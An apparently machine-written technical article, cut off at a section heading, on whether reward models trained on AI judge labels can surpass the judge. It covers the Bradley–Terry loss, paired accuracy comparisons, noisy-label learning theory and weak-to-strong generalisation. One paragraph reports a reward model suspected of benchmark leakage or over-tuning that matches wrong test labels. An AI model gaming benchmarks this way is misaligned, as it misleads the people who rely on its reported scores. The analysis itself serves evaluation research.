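# Whether reward models distilled from AI judge labels can surpass the judge

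## What it means for a reward model to surpass its judge

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses and is meant to give better responses higher scores. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants. The assistant writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the assistant toward those that scored well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, because reward models at first learned from people's choices between pairs of responses. These choices are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers now use a judge instead, which is a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses or to score a single one. Training a reward model on a judge's verdicts is a form of distillation, in which one model learns another's behaviour from its outputs, and the reward model is called the judge's student.

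Some developers of open reward models report that the student ended up more accurate than the judge that labelled its data. If every label came from the judge, it is unclear where the extra accuracy would come from. Answering that requires a fairly exact definition of "more accurate", which is missing from a surprising number of published comparisons.

### From one verdict to a training loss

A judge might compare two responses to the prompt "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?" Response A gives the correct answer, 47, in a single line. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, minus the 6 numbers that are both. Response B has numbered steps under a heading, but it doesn't subtract the overlap and gets 53. If the judge picks B because of its tidy layout, the training set gains a row with B as the chosen response and A as the rejected one, and nothing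 in the row indicates that 47 is correct.

The student usually starts life as an ordinary language model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction: a small linear layer on top of the model turns its final hidden state (the internal representation of the text it has just read) into a single number, the score $r$. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

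$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. Training then looks for the student that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all rows:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

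Suppose the student currently gives A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 0.2, which ranks the pair correctly. It then assigns the judge's verdict, "B", a probability of σ(−0.5), about 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. The training step raises B's score and lowers A's. If the judge had answered "A", the loss would have been 0.47, and the step would have been smaller and in the opposite direction. So on this row, the student's ranking was correct and training pushes it toward the judge's mistake. Whether the student ends up making that mistake depends on all the other rows, in many of which the judge will have picked the correct sum.

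### Agreement with the judge is not accuracy

The loss measures how well the student reproduces the judge's verdicts. Accuracy is a matter of gold labels, that is, labels taken as correct because careful annotators or a verifiable answer settled them. On a pair with one better response there are only four possible outcomes, here with invented counts for a test of 1,000 pairs:

| Judge | Student | Agree? | Pairs | Effect on the student's lead |
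|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | yes | 770 | none |
| right | wrong | no | 30 | −30 |
| wrong | right | no | 50 | +50 |
| wrong | wrong | yes | 150 | none |

The judge scores 80% and the student 82%. The two rows in which they agree don't affect the difference, so the student's lead comes entirely from the 80 pairs on which they disagree. The student must be right on more than half of those pairs to score higher than the judge.

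The student's lead over the judge therefore can't exceed the rate at which they disagree. A student that matches its judge on 97% of test pairs can be at most three percentage points more accurate on those pairs, and a perfect copy has exactly the judge's accuracy. Developers often monitor agreement with the judge on held-out pairs to check that training is going well, which is reasonable if they want a copy of the judge that is cheaper to run. But high agreement isn't evidence that the student surpasses the judge, because a higher agreement rate lowers the maximum possible lead.

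### What makes the comparison fair

The judge and student must be tested on the same items to fill in the four cells. They must also be scored by the same rule, which is difficult because they produce different kinds of output. A reward model reads each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect it, and its scores are decimals that hardly ever tie. A judge that reads two responses side by side may change its verdict when they swap places. A judge that scores responses one at a time in whole numbers often ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs received identical scores. Making the judge compare the two responses directly recovered much of the information lost to ties. On 3,662 tied pairs where one response really was better, it reached a decision 97.9% of the time and had an accuracy of 78.5%.

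*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a test of 350 response pairs, clearly shows how much the scoring rule matters. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that flips a coin therefore scores 25%, while a reward model with random scores gets 50%. On this test, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored 62.29%, and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 40.86% as a judge. Leaving aside ties, the 40.86% counts only the pairs that the judge got right in both orders. If all its other verdicts were contradictory, its accuracy averaged over the two orders was about 70%, and if none were, it was 40.86%. The published totals are consistent with anything in that range, including a judge that is better than the reward model, although Tan and colleagues interpret the gap as a huge margin for the reward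 model.

Other evaluators use different rules for verdicts that change with the order of the responses. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) gives each response half a point, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) records a tie. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) reports both accuracy in one random order and the stricter accuracy that needs both orders right. The differences grow when there are more than two responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) asks for the one correct response out of four, so a reward model with random scores gets 25%. *Open Rubric System* has its pairwise judge compare the correct response with each of the other three in both orders, and counts a win only if the judge picks the correct response all six times. A judge choosing at random would do that on one item in 64. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses judges that score each response from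 1 to 10, and counts any tie for first place as an error. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns that its judge's pairwise scores on RM-Bench, another common test, are not directly comparable with the scores of reward models.

A simple remedy is to give the judge half a point for a contradictory or tied verdict, which is what it would earn on average by guessing. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) comes close to this in the correctness part of its benchmark, PPE, where the judge sees each pair once, in random order, and has to pick one.

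Once the scoring is settled, the comparison also requires that the student learned only from the judge's labels. If the developer added human preferences or removed labels that contradicted known answers, the student may well be more accurate and more useful than the judge, but we can't attribute the improvement to distillation.

### Which judge, and compared with what else

The obvious baseline for a reward model is a single call to its judge, since one call typically produced each training label, but a single call is also the weakest version of the judge. Anyone who can afford to label a training set can afford to ask the judge several times about a test pair, or to ask several judges, and take the majority verdict. That verdict is harder to beat, so a reward model that beats a single call but only matches the majority may have gained no more than repeated calls would provide.

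How much tougher it is depends on whether the votes err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put nine language models from seven families to work on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the gold label. The number of effectively independent votes among $k$ judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

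where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With $k = 9$ and the measured $\bar\phi = 0.391$ this comes to 2.18. The panel reached 72.0% against 71.8% for its best member, and on a second dataset it fell well short of its best member, at 77.7% against 84.2%. The figures that LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* gives for the hard prompts in PPE are a little kinder to panels: an ensemble of judges agreed with people on 68.59% of pairs and the best single judge on 67.71%. So a student of a whole panel should have to beat both the majority and the best member.

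Two further reference points concern the student. One is its base model, prompted as a judge before any training. If the base model already outperforms the judge, the student's lead is little evidence about distillation, because the student started out ahead. The other is the same student trained on gold labels for the same pairs. Its performance estimates what the architecture and data could have achieved with a better teacher, and so how much of the available improvement the judge's labels delivered. This is the most expensive reference point because it requires gold labels.

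### Two kinds of test

On a human-labelled test, accuracy means agreement with what people like, including length and formatting. The human part of PPE contains votes from 6,120 people on 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In LMArena's tables, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judging by its name just rewards length, agrees with the human vote on 59.81% of hard prompts, more than several trained reward models do. A student can therefore gain accuracy on such a test by matching voters' preference for length better than its judge did.

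A verifiable test uses a known answer, a program test or a located error to settle which response is correct. The verbosity baseline drops to 46% on average on the verifiable part of PPE, and to 31% on its programming problems. Tan and colleagues argue that hard questions require this kind of test, because crowd workers short of time tend to favour the answer that looks plausible or is simply longer. They pair one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, GPT-4o, so that style reveals little about which is correct. But when they rebuilt the test from Claude-3.5-Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, though part of that drop reflects harder pairs, since other models' scores also fell. If the student's judge also wrote the test responses, the test may therefore understate the judge's accuracy and make the student look better by comparison.

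Frick and colleagues note that the correct response may not be the one people prefer. A reward model can surpass its judge on tests of correctness and trail it on tests of human preference, or the reverse. A claim that it surpasses the judge is therefore incomplete unless the kind of test is specified.

The tests themselves also contain errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, and flagged 874 items on which more capable models match the official label *less* often. A language model that pooled the opinions of several others judged that 81% of the flagged items had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest, so these rates themselves depend on an AI judge. Combining the two rates gives perhaps 6 or 7% flawed items among the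 roughly 19,000 in the analysis.

Random errors in test labels do modest harm. If 4% of labels are wrong, a true lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.84. Errors that the reward model shares with the test are more dangerous because they inflate its score. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. They suspect either that test items leaked into its training data or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but the model's answers alone aren't enough to determine which. On a test with 4% wrong labels, this difference in agreement would inflate the model's measured accuracy by 1.6 points relative to its peers.

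### How large a lead has to be

A test contains only a sample of the possible questions, so every accuracy has sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.8$, this is 2.1 percentage points on 350 items, the size of JudgeBench, and 0.32 points on 16,000 items, about the size of PPE's human set. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the interval for a score of 80% on JudgeBench is about 76% to 84%.

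Treating two models' scores as unrelated makes the standard error of their difference √2 times that of a single score, or 3.0 points on 350 items. This wastes information, because both models answered the same questions and tended to miss the same ones. A paired comparison uses the difference on each item, which is zero when the models agree. In the table above, they disagree on only 8% of items, so the standard error of the 2-point lead is 1.5 points on 350 items and 0.22 on 16,000, half the unpaired figures. Even so, a 2-point lead on JudgeBench could easily be luck. A lead of that size would need about 765 items to reach the conventional threshold of significance.

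Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published totals. Across many model pairs and tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's accuracy. A student and its judge probably agree more than two unrelated models do, in which case the rule slightly overstates the standard error of the difference between them. Two other factors can make the uncertainty larger than the rule suggests. Wang counts the random seed of a training run as a further source of noise, and a developer who trains one student has the result of only one seed. Items that come in groups also carry less information than the same number of independent items. The verifiable part of PPE takes five pairs from each prompt, for example, and Miller found that on one reading test with many questions per passage,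 the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

### Where a gain could come from

If the reward model still outperforms the judge after these checks, one possible source of its lead is the averaging of random errors. A judge may choose the wrong sum in one pair and the right sum in the next, even though nothing in the pairs explains the difference. A reward model trained on these contradictory labels learns the more frequent verdict. Comparing it with the aggregated judge shows how much of this improvement the judge could have achieved by itself.

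Another is the student's prior knowledge. Its base model was trained on a lot of arithmetic, and may in some sense represent 47 as the correct count before it sees any labels. Labels that are right most of the time might then teach it to score by correctness, even on pairs the judge gets wrong. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), on models that outperform the sources they imitate, draws a related distinction between denoising, which works as long as the sources' errors are uncorrelated, and generalisation, which relies on the model's own bias toward simple explanations. It adds a case that isn't available to a student with a single judge, in which the model learns from each of several sources mainly in that source's field of expertise.

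Everything else is information from outside the judge, such as human labels, known answers or the verdicts of other models. Outside information can be hard to spot. Suppose a developer uses an answer key to delete every row where the judge preferred the wrong sum, including the row with 53 as the chosen response. The remaining labels all come from the judge, but the developer used outside information to select which ones the student would see.

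## How training averages out a judge's random errors

Suppose a judge has a 25% chance of choosing the worse response as the better one, whatever the pair contains. About a quarter of its labels will then be wrong. A reward model trained on these uncorrected labels can still learn to rank nearly every pair correctly, because the errors have no common pattern for it to learn.

### Why the correct ordering fits noisy labels best

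Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved this for rules that sort items into two classes. For a reward model, the item is a pair of responses and the class is whichever response is better. Let η be the probability that a label is wrong, the same for every item and independent from one label to the next. A rule that errs on a share $d$ of the items disagrees with a label in two cases: the rule is wrong and the label right, with probability $d(1-\eta)$, or the rule is right and the label wrong, with probability $(1-d)\eta$. Together this makes

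$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

If η is below one half, the factor $1-2\eta$ is positive, so every extra error a student makes adds to its disagreement with the judge. A perfect student disagrees with a share η of the labels, and any other student disagrees with more. At η = 0.25, a perfect student disagrees with 25% of the judge's labels, and a student that misranks one pair in ten disagrees with 30%. A developer with enough of the judge's labels, and no others, will therefore pick the perfect student by choosing the one that fits them best. That student's agreement with the judge on held-out pairs would level off at 75%, which the developer could easily mistake for a training failure.

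At η = 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above that the best-fitting rule is the correct one turned upside down.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) extended the result to error rates that differ between the two classes. For example, a judge that favours whichever response comes first might err on 5% of pairs when the better response comes first and on 45% when it comes second. As long as the two rates add up to less than 100%, a learner that suitably weights the two kinds of disagreement with the labels still finds the correct rule. A simpler solution for reward-model developers is to randomise the order in which the judge sees the responses. The better response then comes first half the time, and because the order isn't part of the student's input, the judge's position-dependent errors are random for the student, with a single rate of 25%.

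These results count errors, whereas a reward model minimises the logistic loss from the Bradley–Terry model. That difference can matter. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio that methods based on convex losses, a family that includes the logistic loss, can cope badly with random label noise. The danger is greatest for a model too rigid to match how often each label occurs, since it then misranks some items in order to fit others. A large neural network has less to fear from this, though nothing guarantees that it is safe. Natarajan and colleagues also derive a corrected loss. With equal error rates, the loss $\ell$ for a label $y$ becomes

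$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(y) - \eta\,\ell(-y)}{1-2\eta}$$

where $-y$ is the opposite label. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the correct labels. On synthetic data, their methods reached more than 88% accuracy on correct labels after training on labels of which 40% were wrong. That is a student well ahead of its teacher, whose labels were only 60% accurate.

### What the noise costs in data

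Write a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The average label is then $1-2\eta$, while single labels scatter around it by up to about 1. Averaging $n$ labels cuts the scatter to roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the average is half as large, the scatter has to be half as large too for the signal to stand out equally well, and that takes four times as many labels. In general, the number of labels grows roughly as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$:

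| Wrong labels (η) | Remaining signal (1 − 2η) | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

Angluin and Laird's proof makes this precise. A rule with an error rate above ε disagrees with the labels more often than the correct rule does, by at least $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$. The sample has to be large enough that luck can't close this gap for any of the $N$ rules under consideration. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, shows that

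$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2\eta)^2} \ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

labels are enough, where δ is the accepted risk of failure. With a million candidate rules, an error tolerance of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, this is about 61,000 labels at η = 0.25 and 382,000 at η = 0.4. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a version for infinitely many rules, in which a measure of the richness of the class takes the place of ln N. The noise enters that bound as the inverse square of the distance between η and one half, which is the same dependence.

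The absolute numbers are worst cases and a poor guide to how many labels a pretrained language model needs, since it starts out with most of the necessary features. The ratios are more useful. If both judges' errors are random, replacing a judge that is right on 60% of pairs with one that is right on 75% reduces the labels needed by a factor of about six. A developer with a mediocre judge and plenty of unlabelled pairs can instead compensate by labelling more of them.

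### What flipped labels do to the scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability of a verdict matches how often that verdict occurs. If one response is plainly better and the judge picks the other with probability η, the score difference that minimizes the loss is $\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$. This is 2.20 for an error rate of 10%, 1.10 for 25% and 0.41 for 40%.

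On many pairs even error-free labels would be split, because people disagree. If a share $p$ of them favours response A, random flips change this share to

$$\tilde p = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p$$

At η = 0.25, a pair's $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.70, and its score difference shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85. For another pair, $p$ falls from 0.6 to 0.55, and the difference shrinks from 0.41 to 0.20. Both differences keep their sign, and the larger one stays larger.

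The flipped labels no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, so that A leads C by 4.39. After 25% flips, the label frequencies imply leads of 0.85, 0.85 and 1.07, and no three scores can produce all of these. The student can only fit these leads approximately, but any sensible fit leaves B between A and C.

Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so compressing score differences uniformly does no harm by itself. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that selecting the best of several responses also requires only the right order. But with finite data, compression does harm because the differences shrink while the random variation left over from training doesn't, so more of the small differences get the wrong sign.

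### One score per response

A judge can contradict itself in ways that a reward model can't. For example, its verdict on a close pair may depend only on the order of the responses. If that order is randomised, the labels will favour each response half the time. The loss is then smallest when the two scores are equal, so the reward model learns to score the pair as a near-tie.

If a judge prefers A to B in 70% of calls, B to C in 70%, and C to A in 60%, its preferences are circular. Taking the majority of many calls on each pair only produces the same circle more reliably. A student can't represent the circle, because it has to place all three responses on one scale. With equally many labels for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's total of wins, which is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C. The student therefore ranks A above B above C. It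 gives A a 57% chance of beating C, although the judge prefers C in 60% of calls.

If the three responses do have a true order of quality, at least one of the majority verdicts must be wrong, and the student's scores reverse the one with the narrowest majority. This is an advantage over taking a majority vote on each pair separately, though the wrong verdict may be one of the two with larger majorities. Some preferences may also be circular for good reasons, and a single score for each response can't represent them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this long-standing objection to the Bradley–Terry model.

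### Repeated calls and similar items

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic argument for repeated voting. If every voter is independently right with the same probability above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven and about 98% with 101. If each voter's probability of being right is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

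When one judge is called repeatedly on the same pair, the majority verdict converges to whichever answer the judge tends to give for that pair, right or wrong. Many developers also set the judge's sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. A hundred calls then usually return the same verdict, so the majority is about as accurate as a single call.

Training instead averages over different pairs. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to a counting question like the one about multiples of 3 or 5. It picks the correct answer in 700 pairs. In the other 300 it picks the incorrect one because of some accident of wording, which differs from pair to pair. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, repeated calls leave its accuracy at 70%. A student trained on these labels can fit 700 of them with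 one rule, that the correct answer wins, but would need a separate exception for each of the other 300. If the student can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and training stops before it memorises the exceptions, it will rank nearly all new pairs of this kind correctly.

Whether an error is random depends partly on the student. In principle, someone could predict each of the judge's 300 mistakes from the text, but the mistakes average out because the student learns no pattern in them that carries over to new pairs. A different student, better at detecting whatever misleads the judge, might learn to reproduce some of them.

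In practice, a reward model averages out random errors mostly by pooling comparisons of similar responses. Sun and colleagues compare reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where about 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In a typical reward-model training set, each response appears in only one comparison. That is far too few to estimate a separate score for each response, so the model has to estimate scores from features that responses share. For a network that reads fixed embeddings (numerical summaries of the text), Sun and colleagues prove that the learned score differences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. The proof requires the true score to vary smoothly with the embedding, so that responses with similar embeddings have similar quality.

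With a fixed number of judge calls, labeling new pairs is usually more effective than voting repeatedly on the same ones. If a single call is wrong 25% of the time (η = 0.25), a majority vote of three independent calls is wrong 15.6% of the time, and a developer needs 2.1 times as many labels as without errors. Each of those labels takes three calls, so replacing one error-free label takes 6.3 calls, compared with four when each new pair gets a single call. This comparison ignores the cost of generating the pairs and assumes they are similar enough to each other for the averaging to work.

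### The GPT-3 precedent

Well before judge-labelled reward models became common, Wang, Liu and colleagues found in *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021) that student models could outperform the language model that labelled their data. They gave GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, a handful of solved examples and had it label up to 5,120 training items for each of nine tasks, including classifying sentences by sentiment, sorting news by topic and writing headlines. They then trained far smaller pretrained models on these labels, using RoBERTa for classification and PEGASUS for text generation. With enough labels, the small models did better than GPT-3 with the same number of examples in its prompt.

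Wang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about neighbouring items. It assumes that the student gives the same answer to inputs that lie close together. It also assumes that any small set of items has a neighbourhood at least $c$ times its own size, so that wrongly labelled items mostly sit among correctly labelled ones. The student that agrees best with GPT-3 under these conditions has an error rate of at most

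$$\frac{2}{c-1} \times \text{the error rate of GPT-3}$$

For $c = 5$ this is half. The bound guarantees an improvement only if $c$ exceeds 3. Since $c$ can be no larger than the inverse of GPT-3's error rate on its worst class, GPT-3 has to be wrong on less than a third of every class. The theorem requires only that GPT-3's errors be surrounded by enough correct labels, so they don't have to be random. A large, isolated group of items that GPT-3 consistently gets wrong is unlikely to meet this condition.

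The result is at best weak evidence about reward models. GPT-3 was a weak classifier by current standards, and the students were good at this kind of task once trained. Wang and colleagues did not compare the students with a majority vote over several GPT-3 calls, so the experiment can't separate the effect of averaging from that of the students' own knowledge of language. They also found that human labels produced better students when the labeling budget was not a constraint.

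### The inherited ceiling

Real judges don't have one error rate for everything. Consider a judge that is right 90% of the time on 80% of the items, and only 20% of the time on the remaining 20%, perhaps because it falls for long, confident answers there. A single call has an accuracy of

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$$

With many independent calls per item, the majority is right on all of the easier items and wrong on all of the harder ones, for an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy doesn't approach 80% steadily. Three calls give 79.8% and five give 80.5%, because with so few calls the majority is still sometimes right by chance on the harder items. A student that perfectly learns the judge's usual verdict on each kind of item, and nothing else, also reaches 80%. This accuracy is called the inherited ceiling.

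The student scores four points higher than a single call to the judge, but no higher than the aggregated judge. Compared with a single call, it gains eight points on the easier items, where training averages out the judge's occasional mistakes, and loses four on the harder ones, where training also averages out the judge's occasional correct answers.

The ceiling depends on the share of items the judge gets right more than half the time, not on its overall accuracy. A judge that is right 76% of the time on every item has a ceiling of 100%. Averaging can even lower accuracy. If a judge is right 95% of the time on 60% of items and 45% of the time on the rest, a single call scores 75%, but the majority vote, and a model that reproduces it perfectly, score only 60%, because averaging turns near coin tosses on the second group into consistent errors.

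Angluin and Laird give a counterexample of the same kind. It has two items, *a* and *b*, which make up 10% and 90% of the examples, and the correct rule labels both positive. Labels for *a* are wrong 60% of the time and labels for *b* 48%. The correct rule then disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that wrongly labels *a* negative disagrees with only 47.2%. Although fewer than half of all labels are wrong, more data makes a learner that minimizes disagreements more likely to choose the wrong rule.

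The 80% ceiling holds only for a student that treats the two kinds of items differently. A student may exceed it if it can't tell them apart, or if its prior knowledge favours the correct answer on both, because it then learns from what is effectively a single pool in which 76% of the labels are right.

### Reward models trained with injected errors

Several groups have tested the theory by deliberately corrupting training labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the pairs in four public preference datasets. They then trained reward models from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of the accuracy they reached with the original labels. Those trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated rankings, kept 93.3% to 95.4%, depending on the base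 model. Accuracy fell most with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, where the models kept 78.9% to 92.7%.

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets extremely noise invariant, which is generous. Random guessing gets 50% accuracy, so a reward model that falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its lead over guessing. Still, the scores changed as the theory predicts. As the error rate rose, the predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5 instead of reversing. Calibration even improved. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because the models trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

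Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested label swaps in finer steps on HH-RLHF, using 160,800 training pairs, several random seeds and two students, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. DeBERTa stayed above 61% accuracy up to 30% swaps and fell to chance at 50%. Its average score margin shrank much faster, halving by 16% swaps, while Gemma's halved at 33%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin should halve at 25% swaps for close pairs and earlier for clearer ones. DeBERTa's result fits this prediction but Gemma's doesn't, perhaps because one pass through the data was too little for the larger model to reach its optimum.

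Many individual rankings can also change even when accuracy falls only slightly. With 10% of the labels swapped, the student picked a different winner than the model trained on the original labels in 11% of the test pairs. The correlation between the students' scores and response length also rose as the labels got worse, from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% swaps. Even the model trained on pure noise tended to rank longer responses higher.

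HH-RLHF's fragility probably arises because many of its labels were doubtful to begin with. Participants in another of Wu's experiments agreed with them only 56% of the time. If 25% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, swapping a random 30% leaves 40% wrong. By the square rule, training then requires 25 times as much data as it would with error-free labels, up from 4 times before the swap. The doubtful labels affect the test set too. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random, a true loss of 10 points would show up as 5, so Wu's 0.9 points may understate the damage.

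These experiments show that reward models tolerate random errors, but not that they surpass the source of their labels. With 30% of the labels swapped, the training labels still match the originals 70% of the time, while DeBERTa's reported accuracy is only a little above 61%. The synthetic experiment by Natarajan and colleagues is a much clearer case of a student surpassing its labels, reaching 88% accuracy after training on labels that were 60% accurate, but the problem was far easier.

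The tolerance also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu swapped the labels on either the clearest 30% of pairs or the closest 30%, as measured by score margin. Swapping the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact, but swapping the same number of close pairs nearly destroyed it in both students. This is a problem for judge labels, since one would expect a judge to make most of its mistakes on close pairs.

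Sun and colleagues simulated a labeller that becomes less reliable as two responses get closer in quality, with overall error rates between 5% and 38%. They measured how much each reward model improved the selection of responses. Bradley–Terry training worked best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates, a plain classifier trained to predict from each response alone whether it won its comparison worked better.

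*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports a steeper decline. It studies methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant itself on preference pairs with a similar loss and no separate reward model. When the probability of a flip depended on the pair, the accuracy of every standard method fell sharply as the share of flipped pairs rose. The proposed remedy is to learn how likely each label is to be wrong, and the learned probabilities closely matched the true ones. If the flips had been random, the method could have learned only their overall rate.

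## Which errors are inherited and when prior knowledge corrects them

Averaging removes the mistakes that follow no pattern. For a judge's systematic errors, there is a simple argument that the student must inherit them:

1. The judge has a usual verdict on each recognisable kind of pair, for example that a long wrong answer beats a short correct one.
2. As labels accumulate, this verdict becomes the majority label for that kind of pair.
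3. A student with enough capacity can treat each kind of pair separately, so it minimises its loss by following the majority label every time.
4. The student is therefore right on the kinds of pair where the judge is usually right, and wrong on all the others.

This is the reasoning behind the inherited ceiling, under which a judge that is 76% accurate could train a student to 80% accuracy but no higher. A student can exceed the ceiling only if one of the premises fails. If labels are scarce, the student has to generalise from some kinds of pair to others. If its capacity is limited, it may be unable to represent the judge's mistakes. And if pretraining gave it the right features, the true rule may be much easier to learn than the mistakes.

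Prior knowledge helps only because labels and training are finite. With unlimited amounts of both, even a student with a strong tendency toward the true rule would eventually learn every exception to it in the judge's labels. In practice, developers make one or a few passes over a limited dataset, so which patterns the student learns most easily matters a great deal.

### When the judge's mistakes are hard to copy

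Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies it with a crude labeller of film reviews. The labeller calls a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. It always gives the same review the same label, so its errors don't vary randomly between calls.

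A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by putting all its weight on the two words. It then repeats every mistake and has no basis for classifying reviews that have no label. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on embeddings from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that places texts with similar meanings close together. In these embeddings, a scathing review that contains "incredible" probably lies near other scathing reviews, most of which have the correct label.

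Their theorem relies on variants of the two conditions, robustness and expansion, in the theorem about GPT-3's labels. Robustness here only requires the student to give most items the same label as most of their neighbours. Expansion means that if a large set contains some share of the correctly labelled items, its neighbours include at least $c$ times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. A robust student therefore can't reproduce the wrong labels without also making mistakes on many correctly labelled neighbours, which would raise its training loss.

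Let α be the share of wrong labels within one class. For a student that treats all neighbours alike, the bound is

$$\text{error on true labels} \;\le\; \text{disagreement with the given labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

The right-hand side is below α, so that the student is sure to improve on its labels, if it disagrees with them on less than $1.5\,c\,\alpha$ of the items. Lang and colleagues' measurements allow a check:

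| Reviews | Wrong labels (α) | Measured $c$ | $1.5\,c\,\alpha$ | Student's disagreement with labels | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.848 | 14.0% | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.497 | 24.6% | 29% | 35% |

As the bound predicts, the student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but was slightly less accurate than its labeller on positive ones. This check is suggestive rather than conclusive, because finding the true $c$ requires searching too many sets, and a heuristic search may overestimate it.

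Among reviews the labeller had skipped, the student misclassified at most 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones across five training runs. A similar situation arises for reward models when a developer discards pairs on which the judge ties or contradicts itself. The reward model may still rank such pairs well if they resemble pairs the developer kept.

Whether the student corrects the judge's preference for a tidy but wrong sum depends on which pairs the student treats as similar. If it groups pairs by whether the sum is correct, the mislabelled pair sits among many in which the judge picked the correct sum, and the student will probably correct the error. If it groups them by layout, and the judge usually prefers numbered steps even when the sum is wrong, the similar pairs are mislabelled too. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on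 this theory and attributes the correction to items that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The weak labeller gets these items right by using the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them as well.

### How much the student gains from misfit

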